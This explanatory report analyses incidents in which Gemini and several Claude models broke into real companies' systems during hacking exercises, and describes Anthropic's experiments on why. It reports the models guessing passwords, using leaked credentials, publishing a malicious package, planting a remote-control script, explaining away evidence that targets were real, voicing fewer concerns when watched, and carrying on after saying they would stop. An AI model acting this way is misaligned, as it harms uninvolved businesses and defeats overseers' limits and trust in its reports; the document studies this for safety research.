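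Anthropic and OpenAI had both wrongly told their models that they had no internet access. Sabin, Kerns and TechSpot do not report whether Gemini had been told the same, or whether it had been told which systems it could attack.

### Guessed passwords and exposed credentials

In one case, Gemini tried passwords on a protected system until one worked. Kerns calls this brute force, a term that covers anything from a few common passwords to many thousands of automated attempts. The number of attempts would show how persistent Gemini was, but it is not public. Many login pages lock an account or slow down after several wrong guesses, so either this one had no such limit or Gemini needed only a few guesses.

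In the other two cases, Gemini found working credentials in public repositories, where programmers share code online. Developers sometimes leave a password or access key in their code by accident, and anyone who finds it can use it until the owner cancels it. Human attackers routinely search repositories for such mistakes. These cases were break-ins like the first, because Gemini had no permission to use the credentials even though they were public.

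It is unclear how Gemini got from its fictional target to these two companies. TechSpot connects the shared name only with the company whose password Gemini guessed. Kerns presents all three intrusions as results of the search for that one company, with Gemini finding logins for the two others while going through repositories. The credentials may have appeared to belong to the target, or Gemini may have entered these systems to find a way to it.

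The two versions also differ on whether the break-ins happened in one run or several, which affects how much credit Gemini deserves for stopping. If the runs were separate, each copy of Gemini would have started with no memory of the others and stopped after its own mistake. In a single run, Gemini must either have broken into all three companies' systems before realising that any of them was real, or have moved on to another company after finding out, which would make Google's description much less reassuring.

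### What Gemini did once inside

Sabin writes that Gemini stopped as soon as it realised it had accessed real companies, but Kerns writes that it had apparently determined that it was in the wrong systems. A model could leave a system because the flag isn't there, while still believing that everything is simulated. Leaving for that reason would show no concern for the system's owner. Only the model's written reasoning could show which happened, and Google would have to publish it or describe it in more detail.

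In every version of the account, Gemini realised where it was only after breaking in, but how long after is not public. It could have stopped "as soon as it realised" and still have taken anywhere from one action to several hundred after entry, depending on how long it took to work out where it was. Claude's internal research model also stopped when it recognised a real company, but by then it had taken more than 460 actions since its first attack, downloaded files and planted a remote-control script. A one-sentence summary of that run could have read much like Google's account of Gemini.

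The claim that Gemini took no information is the least well supported. Kerns qualifies it with "reportedly" and doesn't attribute it to anyone. TechSpot reports that Google said there was no damage, which is a different claim, because an intruder can copy a database without damaging it.

"Took nothing" most likely means that Gemini did not extract the data it was looking for. It can't mean that Gemini saw nothing, because Gemini probably had to read something in these systems to recognise that they belonged to real companies, and the record of a run normally includes whatever the model reads.

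Google's public account of Gemini is much shorter than Anthropic's July report, which left out some of the damage Claude had done. Nobody outside Google can rule out similar omissions in its account, though none of this suggests that Google is hiding anything.

As of 20 September, according to TechSpot, Google had not said which Gemini model was involved. Sabin describes the incidents as part of routine testing before release, so the model may not have been public yet. Without knowing the version, outsiders can't tell whether the model is now in wide use, or test how a released copy behaves in a similar situation.

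### Gemini and Claude compared

| | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Ways in | Weak passwords, pages with no login, SQL injection, exposed credentials, a malicious package | Guessed passwords, credentials from public repositories |
| Length of run | 1,329 to 2,074 actions in the three runs with timelines | Not published |
| Stopped by its own decision | One of four incidents | All three, according to Google |
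| Information taken | Email addresses, chat histories, files and credentials | Reportedly none |
| Changes to outside systems | A deleted account, a remote-control script, altered settings | None reported; Google says there was no damage |
| Main evidence | One public transcript, Anthropic's timelines and experiments | Press accounts, brief comments by Google and Irregular |

Gemini and Claude used similar techniques. Both relied on careless security, and neither needed to discover a new software flaw. But nothing in the accounts of Gemini resembles Claude's long effort to publish a malicious package in the Mythos 5 incident.

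On the known facts, Gemini also did less harm. Part of that difference may come from how much each company published, because the list of known harm done by Claude grew as Anthropic published more.

Persistence is even harder to compare. The Claude timelines show how long each model worked on its assigned target, when it turned to outsiders' systems and how long it kept going. For Gemini, we know only that it kept guessing passwords until one worked, which could have taken seconds. We also can't calculate a Gemini rate to compare with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, because the press accounts don't give the number of Gemini runs that Irregular or Google checked.

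If Google's account is right, Gemini stopped in all three cases, which is a better record than Claude's. But three cases are very few. A model that stopped only half the time would still stop in all three about one time in eight, if each case was a separate run. If all three break-ins happened in one run, they are even weaker evidence.

Anthropic dealt with this problem by restarting Claude many times from chosen points in its transcripts and counting how often it stopped. No comparable study of Gemini is public. Gemini may reliably withdraw from real systems, or it may have happened to find unusually clear evidence in May. Google's summary is consistent with both explanations, but they lead to different predictions about what Gemini would do next time.

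Google and Anthropic also judge their models by different standards. According to Kerns, Google had not disclosed the incidents because, in Adkins's words, "the model acted appropriately". Anthropic classed the conduct in its own incidents as misaligned, even though one of its models had also stopped unprompted. By Anthropic's standard, breaking into three companies and then leaving would probably not be appropriate. The labels "appropriate" and "misaligned" therefore don't measure how differently the two models behaved.

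Google could settle much of this without releasing a transcript. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* noted that the UK AI Security Institute's report on its own testing incidents named the models, gave the number and nature of the incidents, and said when the institute detected them. If Google published similar facts about Gemini, along with when the model entered each system and when it stopped, readers could tell whether the three break-ins belonged to one run and how quickly the model withdrew.

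### How far human error explains it

Kerns concludes that the details suggest human error, because the break-ins might never have happened if Irregular had kept Gemini off the internet. Security specialists had already made a similar argument about OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, argued that if a test relies only on its sandbox for safety, the sandbox is the weak point rather than the model.

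People exposed these companies by mistakenly leaving the connection open and choosing a name that a real business was using. Irregular has not fully explained the choice of name, at least for the scenario it described in August. It cited human oversight, the real domain's obscurity and the chance that someone registers a matching domain later. Computer scientist Alan Woodward told The Record that these are three different causes and that only one can be the real one. Irregular now proposes repeating the name check before each run, which would directly address only the late registration.

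But the open connection and the shared name can't fully explain the break-ins. Irregular says that in its August scenario, models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs and targeted the real domain in only a handful. The instructions named the same company each time. If Gemini was working in that scenario, the same mistakes were also present in many runs without a break-in, and the outcome depended largely on what the models did.

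The shared name is also a poor excuse for two of the three break-ins. If TechSpot's version is right, only the password case involved the understandable error of mistaking a real company for a fictional one of the same name. In the other two, Gemini used credentials that belonged to another company, and a careful human tester would have checked whose they were before logging in. Gemini evidently could recognise a real company, since Google says it did so each time. It either did not look for signs that the company was real before entering or did not find them convincing until it was inside.

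In fairness to Gemini, its assignment was to break in, and guessing passwords and hunting for leaked keys are ordinary moves in such an exercise. It may also have believed that it was offline. Irregular's Omer Nevo said in Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve* that the models had mistakenly thought the real domain was part of their challenge. He also said that AI matches the world's best researchers at sophisticated attacks but is "at the level of a child" at simpler things, which seem to include checking who owns a system before attacking it.

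Irregular says the incident described in its August statement reveals nothing particularly notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real domain had poor security and most leading models could have broken into it. This is a good argument about capability but not about behaviour, since how easy a system is to enter has no bearing on whether a model should have tried. If models from several laboratories made the same choice, the fault is common, which makes it more concerning.

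Adkins seems to accept that the model matters too. According to TechSpot, Adkins said the incidents show why developers need to train powerful models to act responsibly. Adkins may have meant that Gemini's training had worked, because the model stopped. But if Google credits the model's judgement for stopping, it can't attribute the break-ins to Irregular's configuration alone.

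## Whether Claude recognised that its targets were real

Google says that Gemini stopped once it realised it had entered real companies. Anthropic has published far more about Claude, but what Claude realised is harder to establish. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company, but attacked it assuming the company was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 and the internal research model wrote that they were on a simulated internet, though both could recognise evidence against this when they saw it out of context. The belief may not have mattered much for Mythos 5, because reasons to doubt the simulation did not make it less likely to act.

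### Mistake, concealment or bias

A model that attacks a real company while calling it simulated may simply be mistaken. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, calls a harmful action a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knowingly went against its user's intent. The difference affects the remedy because a simple block may be enough for a confused model, but a model that intends to get around its overseers will also try to get around the block.

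The post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a more innocent explanation. In one of them, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini often treated its tests as puzzles, or as consequence-free simulations in which it should play along. The 2026 conference paper *Model Incrimination* likewise warns that a worrying action can result from confusion, so it does not by itself establish a bad motive.

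In July, Anthropic largely took Claude's statements at face value. It now prefers to explain Mythos 5's behaviour as biased reasoning, meaning that the model read the evidence selectively, in a way that justified carrying on. A model can do this and still sincerely believe its conclusion. This explanation falls between an honest mistake, in which Mythos 5 believed Anthropic's false prompt and read the evidence as well as it could, and concealment, in which it understood that it was on the real internet and wrote otherwise.

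### The four methods

Anthropic's researchers first read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. This is the most direct account of why a model did something, but models leave things out. It can also become less reliable if training scores the reasoning, because the model may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reported that Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to scoring in around 8% of training episodes, though this does not show that the same thing happened to Mythos 5.

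The researchers also asked follow-up questions by cutting a transcript off at a chosen point, inserting a message from a human and recording the model's answer, as if someone had interrupted the run. The wording of the question makes a large difference. "What's going on?" often gets a different kind of answer from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

The third method was resampling, which meant editing a transcript and restarting the model from that point many times to see whether its actions changed. This can show what causes an action without relying on the model's own explanation. But the restarted model inherits its earlier actions, and may continue a plan because it has already started it. In replays longer than one turn, another Claude model also has to make up the results of each command, which may differ from what the real systems would have returned.

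Finally, the researchers searched the models' activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text) for concepts missing from the written reasoning. The tools for this can produce false descriptions, and their results are hard to interpret.

Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most because researchers have the most experience with them. That ranking is questionable here because both methods, unlike resampling, depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly, which is in doubt for Mythos 5.

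Language models also graded most of the results, and Anthropic's staff could not check every grade by hand. A grader that is too strict or too lenient will probably err in the same direction throughout an experiment, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

### The evidence that Mythos 5 explained away

At action 81, Mythos 5 ran into PyPI's check against automated sign-ups and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it was fairly confident again that the internet was simulated. From then on it mostly interpreted new evidence as part of the simulation. It took a long list of real web domains as a sign of how elaborate the simulation was. At action 396 it wondered whether the simulation's cryptocurrency processor had a button for faking a payment. When security vendors' scanners installed its package, it treated the scanners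 as scripted characters in the exercise.

To test whether Mythos 5 could read this evidence correctly, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the result of each command from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly labelled the evidence as real only three times, which Anthropic gives as 1% of all actions. It described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

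Three cases would be only about 0.2% of the run's 1,881 actions, not the reported 1%. The percentages are probably based on a smaller set of around 270 results, but Anthropic does not say so.

The comparison also somewhat exaggerates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question about whether each result was real, while Mythos 5 was working on its task and raised the subject only unprompted. The copies also had no prompt telling them they were in a simulation, and a model that has read such a prompt should need more evidence to change its mind.

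Suppose the prompt justifies 99% confidence that the model is in a simulation, which is odds of 99 to 1. One result that is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation would lower the odds to 33 to 1. The model should still be 97% confident, so it could reasonably dismiss that result. But five independent results of this kind would lower the odds to 99 to 243, and the model's confidence should fall to about 29%. Mythos 5 saw far more than five signs that it was on the real internet, yet it became more certain that it was in a simulation.

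Mythos 5 could avoid this arithmetic only by supposing that the simulation copied the real internet so closely that it would produce the same results, in which case hardly anything the model saw could count against the idea. But someone would have had to build working copies of PyPI, many email providers, a payment company and several security vendors for one hacking exercise, which should have seemed very unlikely from the start. Mythos 5 never tested the idea systematically, and Anthropic calls the model's assessment negligent as well as biased. Anthropic also notes that steps such as searching for cryptocurrency are unlikely to be part of a capture-the-flag exercise.

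Five times, Mythos 5 responded to signs that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work whether it was real or simulated. Three of these remarks came at actions 58 to 60, while it was looking for a public website that both it and its target could reach. Mythos 5 was considering practical questions each time, not a harmful action, so the remarks don't show that it was indifferent to harm, though they might suggest that it did not care whether the internet was real.

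### Fewer admissions of harm as the run went on

Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Around action 70, shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might. The rate stayed around 60% until about action 170, fell to about 15% by action 250, and was close to zero when Mythos 5 published the package around action 1,400.

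Evidence that the internet was real had accumulated over the same period, so an unbiased reader would have become more worried. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5's earlier reasoning and actions influenced how it interpreted new evidence.

The end of the run gives some support to this. When a transcript becomes too long for a model to process, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. After the second compaction, around action 1,690, the rate of acknowledgement jumped to about 40% and then settled around 30%. Losing the full record of its earlier reasoning may have made the model less committed to its conclusion. However, after the first compaction, around action 870, the rate fell to almost zero, so compaction does not reliably have this effect.

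Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary follow-up question, but in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the test's operators would not read. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. Offering privacy may also have led the model to think it had something to confess, which could have raised the rate by itself.

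There was a smaller difference between answers given right after dangerous actions (13% acknowledged harm) and those given after other actions (17%). This is consistent with a model rationalising what it has just done, but the gap is too small to be strong evidence of that.

When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it then claimed that the environment was certainly simulated and that there was no risk. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

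In one exchange, which started from action 81, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 or 2% or less, although it had received no new evidence. It also promised to abort if it met an identity check that looked genuine. That copy of the model never had to keep the promise, but when email providers demanded a phone number in the actual run, Mythos 5 looked for one.

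The acknowledgement rates depend heavily on how and when Anthropic asked. Near action 70, up to 88% of answers acknowledged possible harm. In a separate experiment that restarted the model from actions 58 and 67 with the transcript unchanged, only 10% did so. Anthropic does not explain the difference. The direction of change within one experiment is therefore more informative than any single rate.

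### The experiment at action 67

Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package, and let it run for five turns. Before doing so, the researchers edited the previous turn or inserted a new one so that the results pointed more clearly to either a real system or a simulation. For example, they used genuine or fake information about security certificates, which websites use to prove their identity.

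If Mythos 5 was willing to publish the package only because it believed in the simulation, evidence against the simulation should have held it back. This is what happened:

| Evidence added before action 67 | Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real | Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 11% | About 45% |
| Signs of a simulation | Almost never | About 45% |
| Signs of a real system | 88% | About 45% |

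The added evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote but had no clear effect on what it did. In one replay it wrote that this "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless". Anthropic got a similar result at action 58, before the model had done anything harmful. The model acted outside the exercise in roughly 74% to 89% of those replays, whichever evidence it saw.

Anthropic then added a single, much blunter line to the result of the previous command, stating that the address was a "live host on the public internet" and not a replica. Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route after that, but in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

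Mythos 5 therefore seems to have been willing to attack a target unless it was nearly certain that the target was real. A careful human tester would want near-certainty that a target was fake before attacking it. The choice of rule matters most when the evidence is mixed, as it was for most of these runs.

On its own, Claude would almost never come across the line that worked, because real websites do not include statements that they are not replicas. They do have the kind of evidence that Anthropic added in the weaker version of the experiment, such as a valid certificate, but that evidence did not stop Mythos 5.

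At the end of the weaker replays, Anthropic asked whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems. Mythos 5 acknowledged this in 17% of cases after signs of a real system, 10% with no added evidence and 3% after signs of a simulation. Anthropic sees a mismatch between the model's stated concern and its behaviour. The uncertainty ranges for the 17% and the 10% overlap, so the rise from 11% to 88% in what the model wrote is stronger evidence for a mismatch.

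The experiment shares a common weakness of resampling, which is that every replay kept the model's earlier actions. By action 67, Mythos 5 had been online for 37 actions and had settled into searching for a way to reach the target. A model that saw the same evidence at the start of an exercise might have been more cautious.

### The research model's long deliberation

The internal research model gave the question much more thought. After its target disappeared, it wrote roughly 50,000 tokens about whether the internet was real and ran tests to find out.

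The results looked mixed to the model. At action 613 it noted that a certificate authority, which vouches for websites' identities, exactly matched the publicly known original. But a well-known public storage site was missing, and one reply had come back in 0.155 seconds, which the model considered too fast for a real connection through its proxy. It eventually proposed that the whole evaluation was running in a sealed replica with the clock set to a future date. A model's training data ends before anyone uses the model, so the correct date can look like a future date.

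Anthropic showed these results one at a time to a separate copy of the research model, as it had done with Mythos 5. The copy judged that 66% of the results pointed to the real internet, compared with only 31% for the model during the run. In the run, the model had called 38% signs of a simulation and 24% ambiguous, and had taken no position on the rest. This comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5, and the gap is smaller, partly because the research model was actively assessing the evidence during the run.

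In 75% of Anthropic's replays of the deliberation, the model again concluded that the internet was a simulation, so the original error was not just bad luck. When the replays contained only unambiguous evidence that the targets were real, the model recognised this and never tried to attack them, but every time it began searching for other targets that might be simulated. In some replays, Mythos 5 also accepted that its target was real after the blunt line at action 67, then looked for somewhere else to continue the task.

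When questioned afterwards, the research model also admitted its bias at least partly in every answer and fully in 60% of them. In 28%, it changed its mind and concluded that the internet was real. Mythos 5 was much less willing to admit bias. However, the example question that Anthropic published was leading. Anthropic told the model that it had treated evidence of a simulation as decisive and explained away evidence of reality, and then asked whether this was biased. Language models tend to agree with whoever is questioning them, so some of these admissions may reflect the question more than any insight into the earlier reasoning.

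Anthropic also asked the research model whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said it would not. In 210 of those 225 cases, it then carried on with the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or after narrowing what it planned to do.

### The two Opus models

Neither Opus model relied on the idea that the internet was simulated. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but was mistaken about whether it had permission. When asked directly, it said the company was real in 89% of its answers.

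The early Opus 4.6 checkpoint is harder to classify. According to Anthropic's preliminary assessment, none of its written reasoning described the environment as simulated, but 87% of it treated the machines it was attacking as part of the exercise. About 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to someone unrelated. At action 904, for instance, it wrote that the machines it had found were probably not part of its challenge and could be random cloud servers, but it did not act on the thought. When Anthropic later asked what the machines were, it said in 79% of its answers that someone had built them for the exercise, and in the rest that they were real systems taking part in it.

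### What the models' internal activity suggests

If Mythos 5 knew more than it wrote, its activations might show it. Anthropic looked for this with two tools. The more elaborate one is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into readable text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

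1. One copy of the language model receives an activation and writes a short description of it.
2. A second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original activation from it.
3. Training adjusts both copies so that the rebuilt activation comes closer to the original.

They measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. Their tools reach 0.6 to 0.8.

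A description can get a high score without being true, and the tool often invents details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites accuracy figures for the version built for Claude Opus 4.6. Its claims about a text's general theme were plausible 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about particular names and 24% for claims about details. The post also reports an outside test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which researchers started one NLA from deliberately false descriptions. After training, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normally trained one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. A larger model may give better results, but the test shows that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee accurate descriptions.

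Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that individual claims are unreliable, and recommend looking for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens. They also found that the tool can detect suspicions a model doesn't express. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude recognised it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a common coding test, compared with under 1% of real conversations. The Mythos 5 run would show the opposite mismatch, with the model writing that it is in a test while its activations suggest that it isn't.

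Anthropic found some signs of such a mismatch. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the NLA's description indicated that something was real. When Mythos 5 entered a test card number on what it called a simulated Stripe checkout, the description referred to a real Stripe page having loaded.

The word "real" can mean that a page is on the public internet, or that it loaded properly and works, which would also be true of a page in a good simulation. Anthropic does not report how often the tool describes things as real when a model is in a simulation, so it is hard to say whether 19% is high.

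The second tool, the template lens or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. In sentences where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, words of doubt such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. The tool can only score single words, so it can't show what the doubt was about.

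Anthropic also applied the NLA to follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. For 103 of 2,430 answers (4%), its descriptions repeatedly suggested rationalisation, for example that the model was "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the tool may just have described the text.

The NLA suggested rationalisation in 10 of the 210 answers in which the research model said it would not attack a real target and then continued. Anthropic found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This difference is weak evidence of rationalisation, but it does not rule out the innocent explanation, because a model that stops has no need to argue for continuing. In the research model's original run, a consistent signal of rationalisation appeared at only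 one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real and was still finding reasons to continue.

Anthropic calls all of this weak evidence. The results agree with the answers to the follow-up questions, which is some reason to take them seriously. But no one can check them against what the model believed because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, a model's beliefs can't be observed.

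### The case for an honest mistake

The false prompt counts in Claude's favour. So does the deliberate realism of such exercises, which Anthropic cited in July. In the questioning at action 81, Mythos 5 cited a certificate chain that looked fake to it and a clock that looked simulated. It also considered that the sites might be real and that a proxy might be intercepting encrypted traffic on its way out, but it gave this explanation little weight.

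Some of Mythos 5's behaviour is easier to understand if it believed what it wrote. For example, entering a test card number makes most sense if it thought the checkout page was fake.

*Walter Mitty effects in AI incident*, an essay about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, argues that when actions based on a false story keep succeeding, the success can look like proof of the story. Mythos 5 expected an elaborate exercise in which someone would install its package, so when machines did install it, the installs seemed to confirm that this was an exercise.

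This explains how the belief could have survived, but not why Mythos 5 acted just as often when it doubted that belief. Someone who attacks a company only because they think it is fictional should hesitate when they learn it may be real. At action 67, Mythos 5 frequently wrote that the target might be real, but it did not hesitate any more than before. The honest-mistake explanation better fits the research model, which investigated and never attacked when all the evidence was unambiguous. But that model got the same question wrong in three replays out of four, and read the evidence differently when it had no task to finish, so its error was not just random.

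### The case that Mythos 5 knew

The private-note result and the internal activity are the main evidence that Mythos 5 knew more than it admitted. Its contradictory answers add to the suspicion because, as Anthropic points out, they can't all be honest reports of what it believed. Anthropic had already reported in June, in the model's system card (a safety report), that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. But a model can know that an action breaks a rule without knowing that its target is real.

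The blunt line at action 67 is the best evidence that Mythos 5 didn't already know it was on the public internet. If it had known, the line would have added no new information, yet the line stopped it from using its original route. Mythos 5 may instead have known already and stopped because it could no longer plausibly claim to be in a simulation. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

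A model that knows its developer would disapprove might also hide what it is doing, but Mythos 5 did not try to conceal its plans from Anthropic. Anthropic also found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest or misleading. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a similar result for another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which sometimes cut corners on a coding task. When researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, it did not choose a narrower review after cutting corners. The post warns that a lack of concealment is weak evidence, since a model may suspect a test or fail to see the opportunity.

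There may also be no simple fact about what Mythos 5 knew. The post, drawing on the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey, notes that a model can hold different beliefs at different points in a text, or represent disapproval of an action while another part of the model produces that action. A person who did this would seem to be lying or deceiving themselves, but those descriptions may not fit a language model.

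### How much biased reasoning explains

Biased reasoning explains the research model's behaviour well. The model acted on its conclusion about the internet, that conclusion was biased towards continuing, and the bias persisted when Anthropic replayed the run.

For Mythos 5, the term covers only part of what went wrong. The model did read its evidence selectively, but if weakening its belief that it was in a simulation left its actions unchanged, that belief can't have been their main cause. It looks more like a justification for a plan Mythos 5 would have followed anyway, unless something ruled the plan out completely. Anthropic's other term, recklessness, meaning a willingness to risk harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, fits this behaviour better.

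Mythos 5 would probably have stopped if it had been told plainly that it was on the public internet, though more realistic clues would probably not have been enough. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular could have told it this during the tests, because nobody there knew about the open connection.

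## How permission and reminders affected whether Claude stopped

Claude stopped far more reliably when told that it had no permission than when shown that its target was real. But a reminder of the limits became much less effective within a few turns. The internal research model's decision to stop was also unusual when Anthropic replayed it.

### The permission that Opus 4.7 assumed

Opus 4.7 described its target as a real company in 89% of its answers. Yet in 75% of its answers to another question from Anthropic, it described itself as authorised to access the company's system, and the other 25% were uncertain. The reason it gave for being authorised was that the site must be in scope because it was reachable from the exercise network and the name matched.

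Anthropic also asked the model to divide its confidence among three explanations of what the system was. On average, Opus 4.7 gave 47% to a real company's system, attacked under an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise, and 25% to the system of a real company with no connection to the exercise. The first explanation has some basis, since companies sometimes invite hackers to attack their live systems. But Opus 4.7 continued without checking, even though it saw a one in four chance that it was attacking an uninvolved business.

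Opus 4.7 attacked a system it believed to be real, a clear case of what Anthropic calls recklessness, which doesn't require any wish to do harm. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, but by September it was calling this attack reckless. It still rated the model's conduct less worrying than Mythos 5's, on a scale it describes as subjective.

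Opus 4.7 rarely questioned its permission unprompted. Anthropic replayed key moments of the run, and the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had authorisation in the reasoning of only 1.5% of re-runs. Anthropic then added one more question from a human, asking who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system (the live system its customers use). Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it had no permission.

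In one exchange near the end of the run, the model first gave a 95% probability that it was authorised, on the grounds that taking part in a CTF was itself the authorisation. After a follow-up question, it wrote that it should have stopped as soon as it realised it had reached a real system, and it stopped trying to get the flag.

The follow-up was a leading question, because part of it was about what the model should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant of permission. But it gave Opus 4.7 no new facts about the company, so the model already had the information it needed to reach the right answer and hadn't considered the question without being prompted.

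### What changed when Anthropic withdrew permission

Anthropic then replayed the attack with different pieces of text added to the transcript. The grader separated replays in which Opus 4.7 only read pages or data from those in which it changed data, scanned the system or tried to get around a login.

| Text added to the transcript | Only read | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any action against the target |
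|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | About 69% |
| A domain registration record showing a business several years old | 50% | 16.7% | About 67% |
| A notice in the company's own system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | About 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Proof that the company was real made no difference, as Anthropic had expected, because the model already believed this. The notice forbidding access cut the more aggressive actions by nine-tenths. Most of the remaining actions were mild, such as browsing public pages.

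All these percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 48, so Anthropic probably ran 48 replays of each version. If so, the difference between 69% and 67% is one replay, but the drop from 69% to 23% is much too large to be chance. The true rate behind the 0% result could be as high as about 6%, so that result does not prove that an operator's prohibition always works.

Opus 4.7's behaviour therefore depended on permission, while Mythos 5's did not change in response to ordinary evidence that its target was real. But Opus 4.7 treated the absence of a prohibition as permission, and companies should not have to forbid break-ins explicitly. Professional penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, get the owner's agreement before they start.

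### Reminders that wore off within three turns

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 kept going mainly because it had already started. To test this, Anthropic restarted the model near its harmful actions and inserted a user message limiting it to "the hosts, services, and accounts explicitly named in your task" and telling it to leave every other system alone. The researchers varied the number of turns between this reminder and the point where the model resumed.

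| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| Last thing in the context | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The context is everything the model reads before it acts, including its own earlier reasoning and commands. A few turns of its own activity were enough to make the model disobey an instruction it would otherwise have followed. Anthropic calls this the momentum effect and also found it in Opus 4.7 and the research model. Anthropic suspects the effect also contributed to Mythos 5's biased reading of the evidence.

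The percentages are all multiples of five, so each may come from as few as 20 replays. If so, the results for two and three turns would differ by one replay. Most of the loss came after one turn.

A reminder could lose its force just because more text follows it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports a similar effect in long software-troubleshooting sessions. One model, Mistral Large 3, obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but always included a required incident number. Restating the rules restored compliance. These were formatting rules, and nobody has shown that compliance with limits on hacking declines at the same rate. The decline also tracked the amount of text more closely than the number of turns. One extra turn adds little to a transcript as long as Mythos 5's, so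 the amount of text probably doesn't explain a fall from 90% to 55%.

The content of the intervening turns is a more likely explanation. Anthropic's description suggests that it left the original turns in place after the reminder. If so, Mythos 5 was reading a record in which it had received the instruction and carried on anyway. It could have taken this to mean that the instruction didn't apply to what it was doing.

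An outside experiment suggests that a record of harmful steps leads Claude to continue only when there is also some pressure to do so. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 short scenarios in which three harmful steps had already happened, and asked them to choose the next step from two safe and two unsafe options. Opus 4.7 never chose an unsafe step under a neutral prompt. When one added sentence told it to stay consistent with the earlier strategy, it chose an unsafe step 91% of the time. The same sentence had little effect on any model when the earlier steps were safe.

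In a CTF, the unfinished task may create that pressure. The comparison is loose, though, because Rodríguez Salgado turned off the models' reasoning and made the safe options explicit, whereas Mythos 5 had to identify stopping as an option on its own.

Developers of coding agents already work around fading instructions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent called OpenDev, whose software inserts short reminders as user messages right before the model's next decision. Its developers found that models complied noticeably more often with these than with reminders in the system role, which normally carries the developer's standing instructions. The organisers of a CTF could easily repeat its scope this way before every action. Nobody has tested whether a model would still stop 90% of the time after reading the same sentence a thousand times.

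### A decision to stop that rarely recurred

Later replays restarted the research model from the point where it had recognised a real company and allowed it up to ten actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of them. This gives much less reason for optimism than Anthropic had in July, when it thought the model's earlier decision to stop might mean that more advanced models behave better.

Anthropic then changed what the model read or thought at that point:

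- When the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, or made other identifying details look fake, the model never stopped.
- When they began its reasoning with a statement that the internet was simulated, it never stopped either.
- When they began its reasoning with a neutral statement, it stopped in 14% of replays.
- When they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it stopped every time.

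The research model was thus willing to stop once it accepted that a target was real, but seeing a real company's name seldom convinced it. Mythos 5, by contrast, often wrote that its target might be real and continued anyway. The two results are not strictly comparable, because a flat statement in a model's own reasoning is stronger than the hints Mythos 5 received.

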